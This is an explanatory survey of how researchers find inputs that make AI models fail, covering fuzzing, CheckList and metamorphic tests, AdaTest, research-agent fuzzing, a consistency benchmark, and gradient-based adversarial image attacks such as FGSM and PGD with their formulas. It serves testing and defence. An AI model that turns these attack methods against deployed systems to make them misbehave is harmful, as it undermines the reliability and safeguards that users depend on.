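# Finding Inputs That Make AI Models Fail, and What Those Failures Show

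## Failure-inducing inputs and what they are evidence of

A failure-inducing input is an input on which a computer system gives an output that breaks one of its requirements. Software engineers have long searched for such inputs to test programs. Since about 2013, researchers have also searched for them in neural networks and other learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to examples. Some researchers write test sentences by hand, some use programs that adjust the pixels of an image, and some have one language model converse with another until the second gives a bad output. Each search produces a list of inputs with bad outputs, and whoever receives the list has to work out what those failures show.

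Strong models still fail on some inputs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions were also tested in groups of four close variants, and a model passed a group only if it answered each variant correctly four times. The same five models passed only 86% of the groups on average.

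### The basic terms

The *target model* is the model whose failures someone is searching for. A *failure* is an output from the target model that breaks a stated requirement. For example, a dictation program fails when it writes "fifteen" for a speaker who said "fifty". The *judge* is the rule, person or model that decides whether an output is a failure, like a teacher marking sums against an answer key. Software testers call the judge an oracle, although judges make mistakes.

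A *corner case* is a legitimate but unusual input, often an uncommon combination of ordinary features. One example is a car camera's image of a cyclist carrying a ladder across the road at dusk. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody chose or built to make the target model fail, such as a spam email that uses a zero for the letter "o" to get past a mail filter. A corner case is also an adversarial input if somebody chose it to make the model fail.

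A *failure mode* is a describable class of inputs on which the target model fails much more often than on other inputs. If a speech recogniser garbles most calls from moving trains, for example, those calls are a failure mode. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the failures in a mode to share an error mechanism or an underlying cause. But people can often describe the class long before they know the mechanism, so it is safer to treat the cause as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

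### Origins in software testing

The argument over what a found failure proves is older than machine learning. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) records a NATO-sponsored conference held near Rome in October 1969, where Alan Perlis argued that a number of test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the problem of testing. Edsger Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Peter Lucas then described a compiler error that a mathematical proof had exposed and the product tests had missed. When another participant asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, Lucas said that nobody knew.

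Dijkstra explained his remark in *Notes on Structured Programming*. A machine at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> pairs of such numbers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, can try only a negligible share of the pairs and may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the box and build programs whose structure makes it possible to show convincingly that they are correct.

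Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace their project to a night when rain on a dial-up telephone line added stray characters to one author's commands and crashed the programs that received them. They wrote a program called fuzz to generate random characters and fed its output to 88 standard utilities on several versions of Unix. Depending on the version, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Testers still call this method fuzzing.

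In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used optimisation to find changes to an image that were too small for a person to notice but made a neural network mislabel it. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich, whatever the original showed. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

A learned model differs from a Unix utility or a multiplier in ways that affect every later step. One is that it seldom has a full specification. Anyone can check whether a multiplier gave the one right product, but nobody can write down which of all the messages a customer might send are urgent. A company writes a few rules and leaves the rest to judgement, so an apparent failure can turn out to be a disagreement about what the model was supposed to do.

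A neural network's failure can also seldom be fixed by correcting a single faulty line. Miller and colleagues could trace crashes to mistakes in the code and offer fixes, but a neural network contains no line of code for negation or for coffee mugs. There is no separate component to test either, because engineers rarely build a modern language-processing model one component at a time, as Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of images built to fool one network also fooled networks with a different design or separate training data, which is hard to explain by a local error in one set of parameters. Dijkstra's remedy of examining the program's internal structure is only partly available here. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI testing with ordinary security testing and lists as a core difference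 that it is often difficult to understand why an AI system failed in a particular case.

### The five parts of a search

A heating company might use a model to sort customers' messages into "urgent" and "routine". The company's written rule makes a message urgent if it reports a leak, or heating that has failed more than once in a week. An engineer looking for messages that the model misfiles has to settle five things, even if she doesn't think of them separately.

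She needs a space of allowed inputs, say any English message of up to 200 words, and a score to maximise, such as the probability that the model assigns to "routine" when the right label is "urgent". She also needs a way to generate inputs, which could be a colleague who writes them, a program that swaps words, or a language model that rewrites old complaints. A judge then compares each label with the company's rule. Lastly, she needs a validity rule to exclude messages that no customer would send and rewordings that change the right answer.

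*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for attacking language-processing models, builds each attack from four parts: a goal function that defines success, constraints that the altered text must respect, a transformation that generates candidate changes, and a search method that chooses among them. The goal function serves as both the score and the judge. The two are worth separating because a search can raise the score a lot without producing anything a careful judge would call a failure.

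| Part | Random characters (Miller and colleagues) | Altered images (Szegedy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Space of inputs | Streams of up to 100,000 characters | All images of a fixed size |
| Score | None | Closeness to the original image, combined with the network's confidence in a chosen wrong label |
| Proposing procedure | Random generator | Numerical optimisation |
| Judge | Did the program crash or hang? | Does the network give the wrong label? |
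| Validity rule | Almost none | Pixel values in range, change as small as possible |

Changing any of these parts changes what the search finds. Szegedy and colleagues compared two ways of altering images of handwritten digits. A network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after optimised changes with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread. The failures lie in small pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits, so a tester who used only random noise would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

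Comparisons between searches are often hard to interpret because several parts of the attack change together. In the TextAttack experiments, a model that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative was right 77% of the time on unaltered text. Under five ready-made attacks, its accuracy ranged from 2% to 65%. Those attacks differ in their word changes and validity rules as well as their search methods, so the results do not show which of these caused the differences in accuracy.

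*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that most of one attack's apparent success came from a lax rule about which altered inputs were valid. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with supposed synonyms until the model's label changes. It succeeded on 91.1% of 1,000 film-review sentences, but many replacements were not synonyms. One turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a model that stops calling such a review positive has arguably done nothing wrong. When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds until human raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker, success fell to 10.6%. Switching to a search method that needs far more computation raised success only slightly, from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose rules and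 from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones.

A bad judge can do the same. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming run, a deliberate attempt to make a model produce undesirable outputs, in which the automatic scorer reported many successes. Most were refusals that the scorer flagged because they quoted the forbidden phrase. According to the paper, typical pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a scorer flags 45 of them and 285 harmless replies, so only 14% of its reported failures are real. Judges can also miss failures. Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and hangs, so a utility that finished normally with a wrong answer passed.

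The failures a search finds also depend on how it scores inputs and which inputs it can try. A search that stops at any failure will usually return a different input from one that looks for the most likely failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate tasks, with estimating the probability of failure as a third. A search limited to text would have missed the errors of visual perception that made up 73% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues recorded.

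### Three claims: possibility, frequency and cause

Suppose the heating company's engineer finds this message: "There hasn't been a day this week when the heating didn't cut out." The two negatives cancel, so the heating has failed every day and the message is urgent under the rule. The model files it as routine. People may conclude that the model can misfile an urgent message, that it often does, or that it does so because it cannot handle double negatives. Of these claims, the finding alone comes close to supporting only the first.

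To establish that the model can fail, the engineer has to show that the failure is real. Two staff members should read the message without seeing the model's label and agree that it is urgent, and someone should confirm that a customer might write such a sentence. These checks matter because many apparent failures of a model come from faults in the test. In their final audit, Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 of 251 groups of questions for faults such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task, though all 251 had passed a test on human volunteers.

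The engineer should also run the message again on the same version of the model. If the model samples its output at random, the same message may produce the failure on some runs and not on others. Fourteen failures in 20 runs would put the elicitation probability, the chance that this fixed input produces the failure, at around 0.7. Even a low probability would show that the failure is possible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that a reproduced failure shows the model is capable of the bad output, while a test without failures can't settle whether it is.

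The engineer kept this message because it failed, so estimating how often the model fails requires different evidence. The failure rate is the probability of failure on an input drawn from a stated distribution, and the distribution that matters to the company is its own mail. So she draws 20,000 past messages at random and finds 60 double negatives among them. Staff label the 60 by hand and find that the model misfiled 24. That is 40% of the double negatives but 0.12% of all messages, or about six a day if 5,000 arrive daily. Quoting either percentage without its denominator would mislead. If a cold spell triples the share of double negatives, the daily number of these failures triples too, even though the model hasn't changed.

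The search's failure count cannot replace this sample. If a program wrote 300 double negatives and the model misfiled 210, the 70% failure rate would mostly reflect how the program writes. Huang and colleagues ran three automated search methods against the same small Llama model, starting with questions from the same exam. The model got 46%, 67% or 86% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the method. None of these is the rate at which users encounter errors. Kaur makes the general point that a measured harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling as well as the model, so changing the procedure changes the rate even when the model stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* has the same limit, since it kept only questions that at least one model in its trial panel had failed.

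The claim about cause is the hardest to support. "It cannot handle double negatives" is one explanation of the misfiled message, but there are others. The words "didn't cut out" may pull the label towards routine wherever they appear. The sentence pattern may be rare in the training data. Or the software in front of the model may strip apostrophes, in which case the model is not at fault at all. The engineer can separate these by changing one feature at a time:

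- "The heating has cut out every day this week" keeps the facts and drops the negatives. If the model files this correctly, the topic is not the problem.
- "There hasn't been a day this week when the heating worked" keeps the pattern with a single negative.
- "It isn't true that the boiler isn't leaking" has two negatives and different words. If the model gets this right, double negation is too broad a diagnosis.
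- The original with "has not" and "did not" written out tests the apostrophes.

She would want dozens of sentences of each kind, all held out from the search. Huang and colleagues draw a similar contrast by pairing failures at the edge of a cluster with the nearest question the model answered correctly, to see where the failures stop.

Tests of real systems show that a plausible explanation for a failure can easily be too broad. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services that label text as positive or negative. Microsoft's service failed on 18.8% of sentences such as "The food is not poor", where "not" cancels a negative word, but on all of the sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Both kinds of sentence negate something negative, so testing only one kind would have led to a wrong conclusion about how the service handles negated negatives.

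Even a clean set of contrasts shows only which feature of the input matters, not what happens inside the model. That may be enough for the heating company to act on. If the cause is stripped apostrophes, the maintainer (whoever can change the model or the product around it) could fix it in an afternoon with ordinary code. If the model really has trouble with double negatives, the maintainer would probably need to add new training examples and then test a fresh sample of mail to see whether they helped.

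## Tests written by people and generated by rules

A tester can look for failures by listing what a model ought to be able to do and checking each item. Ribeiro and colleagues made a method of this in 2020 and called it CheckList. The tester draws a grid whose rows are abilities that the task calls for, such as knowing the vocabulary, handling negation, recognising names or following the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

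- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with known right answers. A model that labels text as positive or negative should call "I despised that aircraft" negative.
- An *invariance test* changes something that should make no difference. A tweet about flights to Cuba should keep its label if Cuba becomes Canada.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer one way, or at least not the other way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its label more positive.

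To fill a cell of the grid, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a short list of words for each slot. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, including these:

- I didn't love the food.
- I didn't like the service.
- I can't say I love the flight.
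- I can't say I like the food.

The model should label all 12 negative. If it fails on the six with "can't say I" and passes the other six, the failures come from that phrase rather than from negation in general.

The models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2019 and 2020 are now outdated, but the results show why the grid has several columns. Google's service passed every simple test of names, yet its label changed on 20.8% of tweets when one place name replaced another. The results also show how an average can hide a weakness. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences containing negation in a standard set of film reviews, but they failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

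A result like this shows that a model fails at a named ability on sentences of a known form, but it is no evidence about abilities missing from the grid. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to spend two hours testing a BERT model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. A third of them got no guidance, a third got a list of abilities to consider, and the rest got the list and the template tools. Participants rated the severity of what they found from 1 to 5, and the bug counts below include only tests rated 3 ("worth investigating and fixing") or higher.

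| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. Templates multiplied the number of inputs by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, and groups of six are too small to establish that difference. The unguided testers' main problem was that they didn't think to test negation or the order of events. Experienced teams have similar gaps. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service already had its own negation benchmark, but it found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour CheckList session.

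### Checking answers against each other

Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, because the tester only compares two outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers use when they don't know the right answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the technique to Chen, whose first paper on it appeared in 1998. Suppose a program computes squares and the tester cannot work out the square of 48,317. She can still run the program on −48,317 and check that the two results match. In general, the tester picks a relation between inputs that should guarantee a relation between outputs:

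R<sub>in</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ R<sub>out</sub>(f(x<sub>1</sub>), f(x<sub>2</sub>))

The test reports a failure when the inputs satisfy the first relation and the outputs break the second.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found an error in a version of GPT-4 this way. They asked whether a second statement followed from a first, and the model answered "neutral", meaning that the first didn't settle whether the second was true. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, the model answered that the second did follow. At least one answer had to be wrong, and the test showed this without anyone having to know which one.

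A number and its negative always have the same square, but relations about language often have exceptions. One common relation is that replacing a word with a synonym should leave a model's output unchanged. This is reasonable for "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?", but not for a model that scores how positive a review is, because "The movie was superb" is stronger praise than "The movie was great" and should get a higher score. Even when a relation is sound, a program can apply it badly. One program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a wrong answer to a question garbled this badly hardly counts as a failure of the model.

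Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models. The outputs broke the relation in 18% of tests. They examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. This sample had equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could differ. They also ran every violating pair nine more times. Only 28% of the pairs broke the relation in all ten runs, so a single attempt to reproduce a violation may well fail.

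Metamorphic tests also miss errors that a model makes consistently on both inputs. Cho and colleagues counted such errors using data with known answers. The model's first answer was wrong in 37% of tests, but the relation still held in 27% and broke in only 10%. The check therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong first answers.

Most invariance tests also apply a change at a single strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) varied the strength in five steps, turning 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 checked tests. It defines a model's "collapse point" as the lowest step at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems. All four models, none of them recent, reached this point when Golsefid appended instructions that conflicted with the task. They also did badly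 on problems with an impossible premise, computing an answer when they should have objected.

### A language model proposes and a person steers

CheckList's templates still depend on a person to think of the sentence. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) instead uses GPT-3, a language model, to write the tests and a person to judge them. In each round, the paper's tool, AdaTest, gives GPT-3 about seven existing tests on a topic, usually placing those closest to failure last, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 then writes 25 to 150 new tests. AdaTest runs them all on the target model, ranks them by how badly the model does, and shows the person the top few. The person throws out the invalid ones, and the rest go into the next round.

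In this way a tester can start from sentences that the model handles correctly and work towards ones it gets wrong. One user started with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment model gave zero probability of being positive. Over several rounds the user accepted "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28), a similar sentence about Thai escargot (0.6) and finally "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94).

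Ten experts with eight minutes per task found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people with no technical background to find harmless political statements that a moderation service rated as toxic. The participants found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as by writing sentences themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice explains some of the gain, but the researchers estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

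Some of the new failures were in areas CheckList had covered. Microsoft's service had passed CheckList's simple tests about social groups, and Ribeiro and colleagues had warned at the time that passing them did not show that the service was fair. Starting from those tests, GPT-3 soon generated "I am a racial minority", which the service labelled negative. The results also depended on who steered GPT-3. When the non-experts role-played someone from the other political side, outside raters accepted their tests only half as often as when they wrote for their own side.

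AdaTest has a second loop for repairs. The maintainer trains the model further on the failed tests and then searches again, because the first repair often overcorrects. One model labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on those failures, it labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, and another round corrected that. Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired six topics in each of two tasks, repeating the loop until new failures became hard to find, which took about three or four rounds. These repairs usually fixed the chosen topics and some others without pushing any other topic's failure rate above 20%. Training on CheckList's template sentences, or on only the first round of AdaTest failures, often pushed other topics above 20%. Repeating the search therefore seems to account for much of the benefit, but these results don't settle whether the repairs last.

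The rule of stopping when failures become hard to find is weak, because the difficulty depends on the searcher as much as on the model. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a later search of a question-matching model that had been through AdaTest's repair loop for six topics. The new method, which also used GPT-3, quickly found about five more kinds of failure in each topic.

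### Fuzzing rules built from observed defects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMBERS*, based their list of things to test on past failures of research agents, which split a question into sub-questions, search the web and assemble an answer from what they find. From 1,932 runs of three such agents, they randomly selected 384 wrong ones and read each log to find the earliest error that the agent never corrected. The error was in how the agent formed its sub-questions in 252 runs (65.6%), in the web search in 93 and in the final reasoning in 39. One agent needed to find when a film's story takes place but dropped the word "setting" from its query, which made it likely to find the release date instead. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with the errors corrected, so the figures show where the first visible mistake appeared but don't prove that it caused the wrong answer.

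Li and colleagues sorted the errors into nine kinds and wrote nine rules for altering questions or search queries. Each rule imitates something that had already caused an agent to fail, unlike the Unix fuzzer of 1989, which produced random characters. One rule replaces a name with an indirect description, and another rewords a search query as casual speech. The program starts from questions that the agent has answered correctly three times in a row. A language model applies a rule and checks the facts online, the agent tries the altered version, and the language model then judges the agent's answer. The program ran for 24 hours on each of 16 combinations of agent, underlying model and question set. It produced 8,340 inputs that the judge marked as failures, 3.21 times as many as the better of two rival methods.

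Several of these failing inputs may reflect the same defect, and some are not failures at all. Human reviewers checked 384 of the generated inputs and found that 93.5% still asked for the same thing, 88.8% kept all the information needed to answer, and 88.0% of the automatic verdicts were right. The most productive rules made context vaguer (66% of the resulting inputs failed) or descriptions more obscure (55%). Such changes were also the most common way the program spoiled a question. Among the faulty inputs that the researchers examined, 63% had lost a detail needed to identify the answer, such as the year in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest. Some of the failures attributed to these two rules may therefore come from questions that nobody could answer.

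The agents also attempted each altered question only once. If an agent gets a question right 80% of the time, it has about an even chance of passing the entry test of three correct answers (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). It would then fail one altered version in five even if the alteration made no difference. Rerunning the original question alongside each altered one would separate failures caused by the alteration from those due to chance, but would allow fewer tests.

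Li and colleagues acknowledge that rules drawn from known defects may miss kinds of defect absent from their sample. For agents that must follow a written policy, the policy can supply a list of what to test. *AdaT²* (2026) tests conversational agents for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. It measures coverage by counting how many explicit policy boundaries the tests reach, and on which sides. This count can expose gaps in the testing of written rules, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

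### Easy questions that some model got wrong

Kelly and colleagues also began with known failures when they built *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected absurd AI mistakes that people had posted on social media, identified the simple skills involved and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a variant of a question only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. Four people then answered each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three got right.

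People answered 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly. The five best models scored higher on one try, so "easy for people" doesn't mean that people do better than the models. The models' average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. Nobody has measured how people would do under that rule.

Like the failure count of a search, the score on a test selected for model errors doesn't estimate ordinary performance. Suppose a model misses 200 of 10,000 everyday questions, and someone makes a test out of those 200. If the model always misses them, it scores 0% on the test, even though it gets 98% of the everyday questions right. If the errors were random, it scores about 98% on the next attempt. The test score depends on how stable the errors are and doesn't measure how common they were. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of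 2,500 very hard academic questions, has the same problem because it excluded any question that the leading models could answer. That rule partly explains the low scores at its launch.

Kelly and colleagues accept the point but reply that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so they did not select questions to target those models' errors. This reduces the problem, but newer models can share the weaknesses of older ones. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 86% therefore describes these 136 groups of questions and can't be assumed to hold in everyday use. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all of them faced the same questions.

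Scoring for consistency shows whether a model fails a question always or only sometimes, though it can't undo the selection. Each model answered each question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. The group's score is the product of the results for its four versions, so one wrong answer among the 24 lowers the score from 1 to 1/3.

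Models that score similarly on one try can score very differently under this rule. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors had been random, it would have passed about 70% of the groups (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It passed 92.4% because nearly all of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind on one try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it failed only sometimes. A maintainer can reliably reproduce the first kind of failure, but a single check will often miss the second.

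The maintainer can make more specific decisions using the results for each skill. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On questions about reading images, such as counting objects, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Paying for longer reasoning would therefore do little for someone who needs that model to count objects in photographs.

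## Inputs optimised against a particular model

CheckList, AdaTest and the fuzzing programs use only the target model's outputs. A tester who also has the model's parameters can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the model's error. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, because an image is a list of numbers and the size of a change is easy to measure.

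Let x be a photograph, y its right label and θ the model's parameters. The loss J(θ, x, y) is a number that rises as the model gives the right label less probability. Training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attack keeps θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the photograph that raises the loss as much as possible:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), where δ changes no pixel value by more than ε

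The limit ε (epsilon) acts as the validity rule. If ε is small enough, the altered photograph looks the same to a person, so the correct label doesn't change and nobody has to check each image. Image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, and researchers state ε in those units, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to find such a change in one step:

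δ = ε × sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> J gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The method uses only the sign of each rate. To increase the loss, it raises the pixel value by ε if the sign is positive and lowers it by ε if the sign is negative.

A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results to get a score. Half of the weights are +0.05 and half are −0.05, and a positive score means "cat". One photograph of a cat scores +2, which the program converts to an 88% probability of "cat". An attacker moves every pixel value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so all 10,000 together lower it by 5. The score falls to −3,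 and the probability of "cat" falls to 5%.

In general, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The limit applies to each value separately, so the combined effect grows with the size of the image. Random changes mostly cancel out. If the attacker tossed a coin to choose the direction of each 0.01 change, the total would typically shift by about 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth as much.

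Goodfellow and colleagues tried the one-step method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range, but the digits were almost pure black and white, so people could still read them easily. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their parts behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument and found that the path from an image to its adversarial copy crosses many separate linear regions. So although many small changes adding up explains why an attack can work at all, deep networks are not simply large versions of the cat-and-dog program.

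### From one step to many

In a deep network, the gradient at the original photograph can be a poor guide to what happens a few levels away. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Π(x<sub>t</sub> + α × sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x<sub>t</sub>, y)))

The symbol Π means that any pixel value more than ε from its original is reset to the nearest value within that limit. With a limit of eight levels and steps of two, a value that starts at 100 can rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108 but no further. If the gradient changes sign after the second step, the value moves back to 102, a correction that a single large step cannot make. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard attack for evaluating defences.

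PGD can still stop at a change that is not the worst one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around an image. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the runs reached similarly high losses, which suggested, but did not prove, that PGD comes close to the worst change any gradient-based method would find.

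A weak search can make a model look safe. Engineers defended networks against one-step attacks by training them on those attacks, and attackers then broke the same networks with repeated steps. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a long series of such exchanges, in which each defence countered known attacks and the next attack got around it.

### Image results from 2013 to 2026

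In the first image attacks, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The attacks often transferred only partially to other networks. Digits altered to fool one small network caused errors 20.3% of the time in another with half as many units per layer.

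In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, change its label for a photograph by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They also tried *adversarial training*, which means repeatedly generating attacks against the current network and adding them to its training data. This cut a digit classifier's error rate on images altered by the one-step method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

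Adversarial training is still the most common defence, and it has improved a lot. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with models that had no such training. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Image set | Largest change per value | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
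|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network has almost no protection. One that labels 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly can get under 1% right when an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. Adversarial training therefore brings a large gain, but it reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The last column exaggerates this loss, since some of the best ordinary models have better designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

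The accuracies under attack are upper bounds. The 62.12% on ImageNet is the share of photographs on which all four attacks failed, and a better search might succeed on some of them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested other ImageNet classifiers with both 100 steps of PGD and AutoAttack, using the same 1,000 photographs and the same limit. One classifier scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Using only PGD would have missed failures on about 60 of the photographs.

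### A fault in the model or a pattern in the data

An invisible change to a picture of a dog can make a network label it "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that such errors come from something true the network has learned, rather than from a malfunction. Images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that really do help to predict the label. The attack changes those patterns and leaves the visible shapes alone.

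Their definitions make this precise. A feature φ is a measurement of the image that gives each class a score, and φ<sub>y</sub>(x) is its score for the right class. The feature is useful if that score is high enough on average, and robustly useful if it stays high enough after the worst allowed change:

- useful: average of φ<sub>y</sub>(x) ≥ ρ
- robustly useful: average of the lowest φ<sub>y</sub>(x + δ) over allowed changes δ ≥ γ

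Here ρ and γ are chosen thresholds. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful.

The main evidence comes from networks trained on altered pictures. The experimenter alters a picture of a dog slightly, until a trained network classifies it as a cat, and then labels it "cat". She does the same for the whole collection, choosing the new labels at random, so that nearly all the pictures look mislabelled to a person. She then trains a new network on these pictures and tests it on ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, and the new network got 62.0% right, where guessing would get 10%. It could only have learned about cats from the invisible changes. In a harder version, each class always took the label of the next class in the list, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to a wrong answer.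 The new network still got 33.4% right.

This shows that some adversarial changes carry real information about the classes, but not that all of them do. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran built altered images that fooled one network but not other networks of the same design. Crawford and colleagues trained on images like these and got accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing. So at least some adversarial inputs exploit a quirk of one set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the faint patterns are less useful than ordinary features, because a network can't learn good general descriptions of images from them alone.

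Crawford and colleagues then tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more networks that differed from the target only in their random starting parameters, and scored each attack by how far it moved the four networks' average output. A score of 1 means the output moved as far as it would between two ordinary pictures, one from each class. A score near 0 means the attack worked on the target but hardly affected the other networks. The researchers call such inputs "adversarial bugs".

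| Largest change per value | Target's accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

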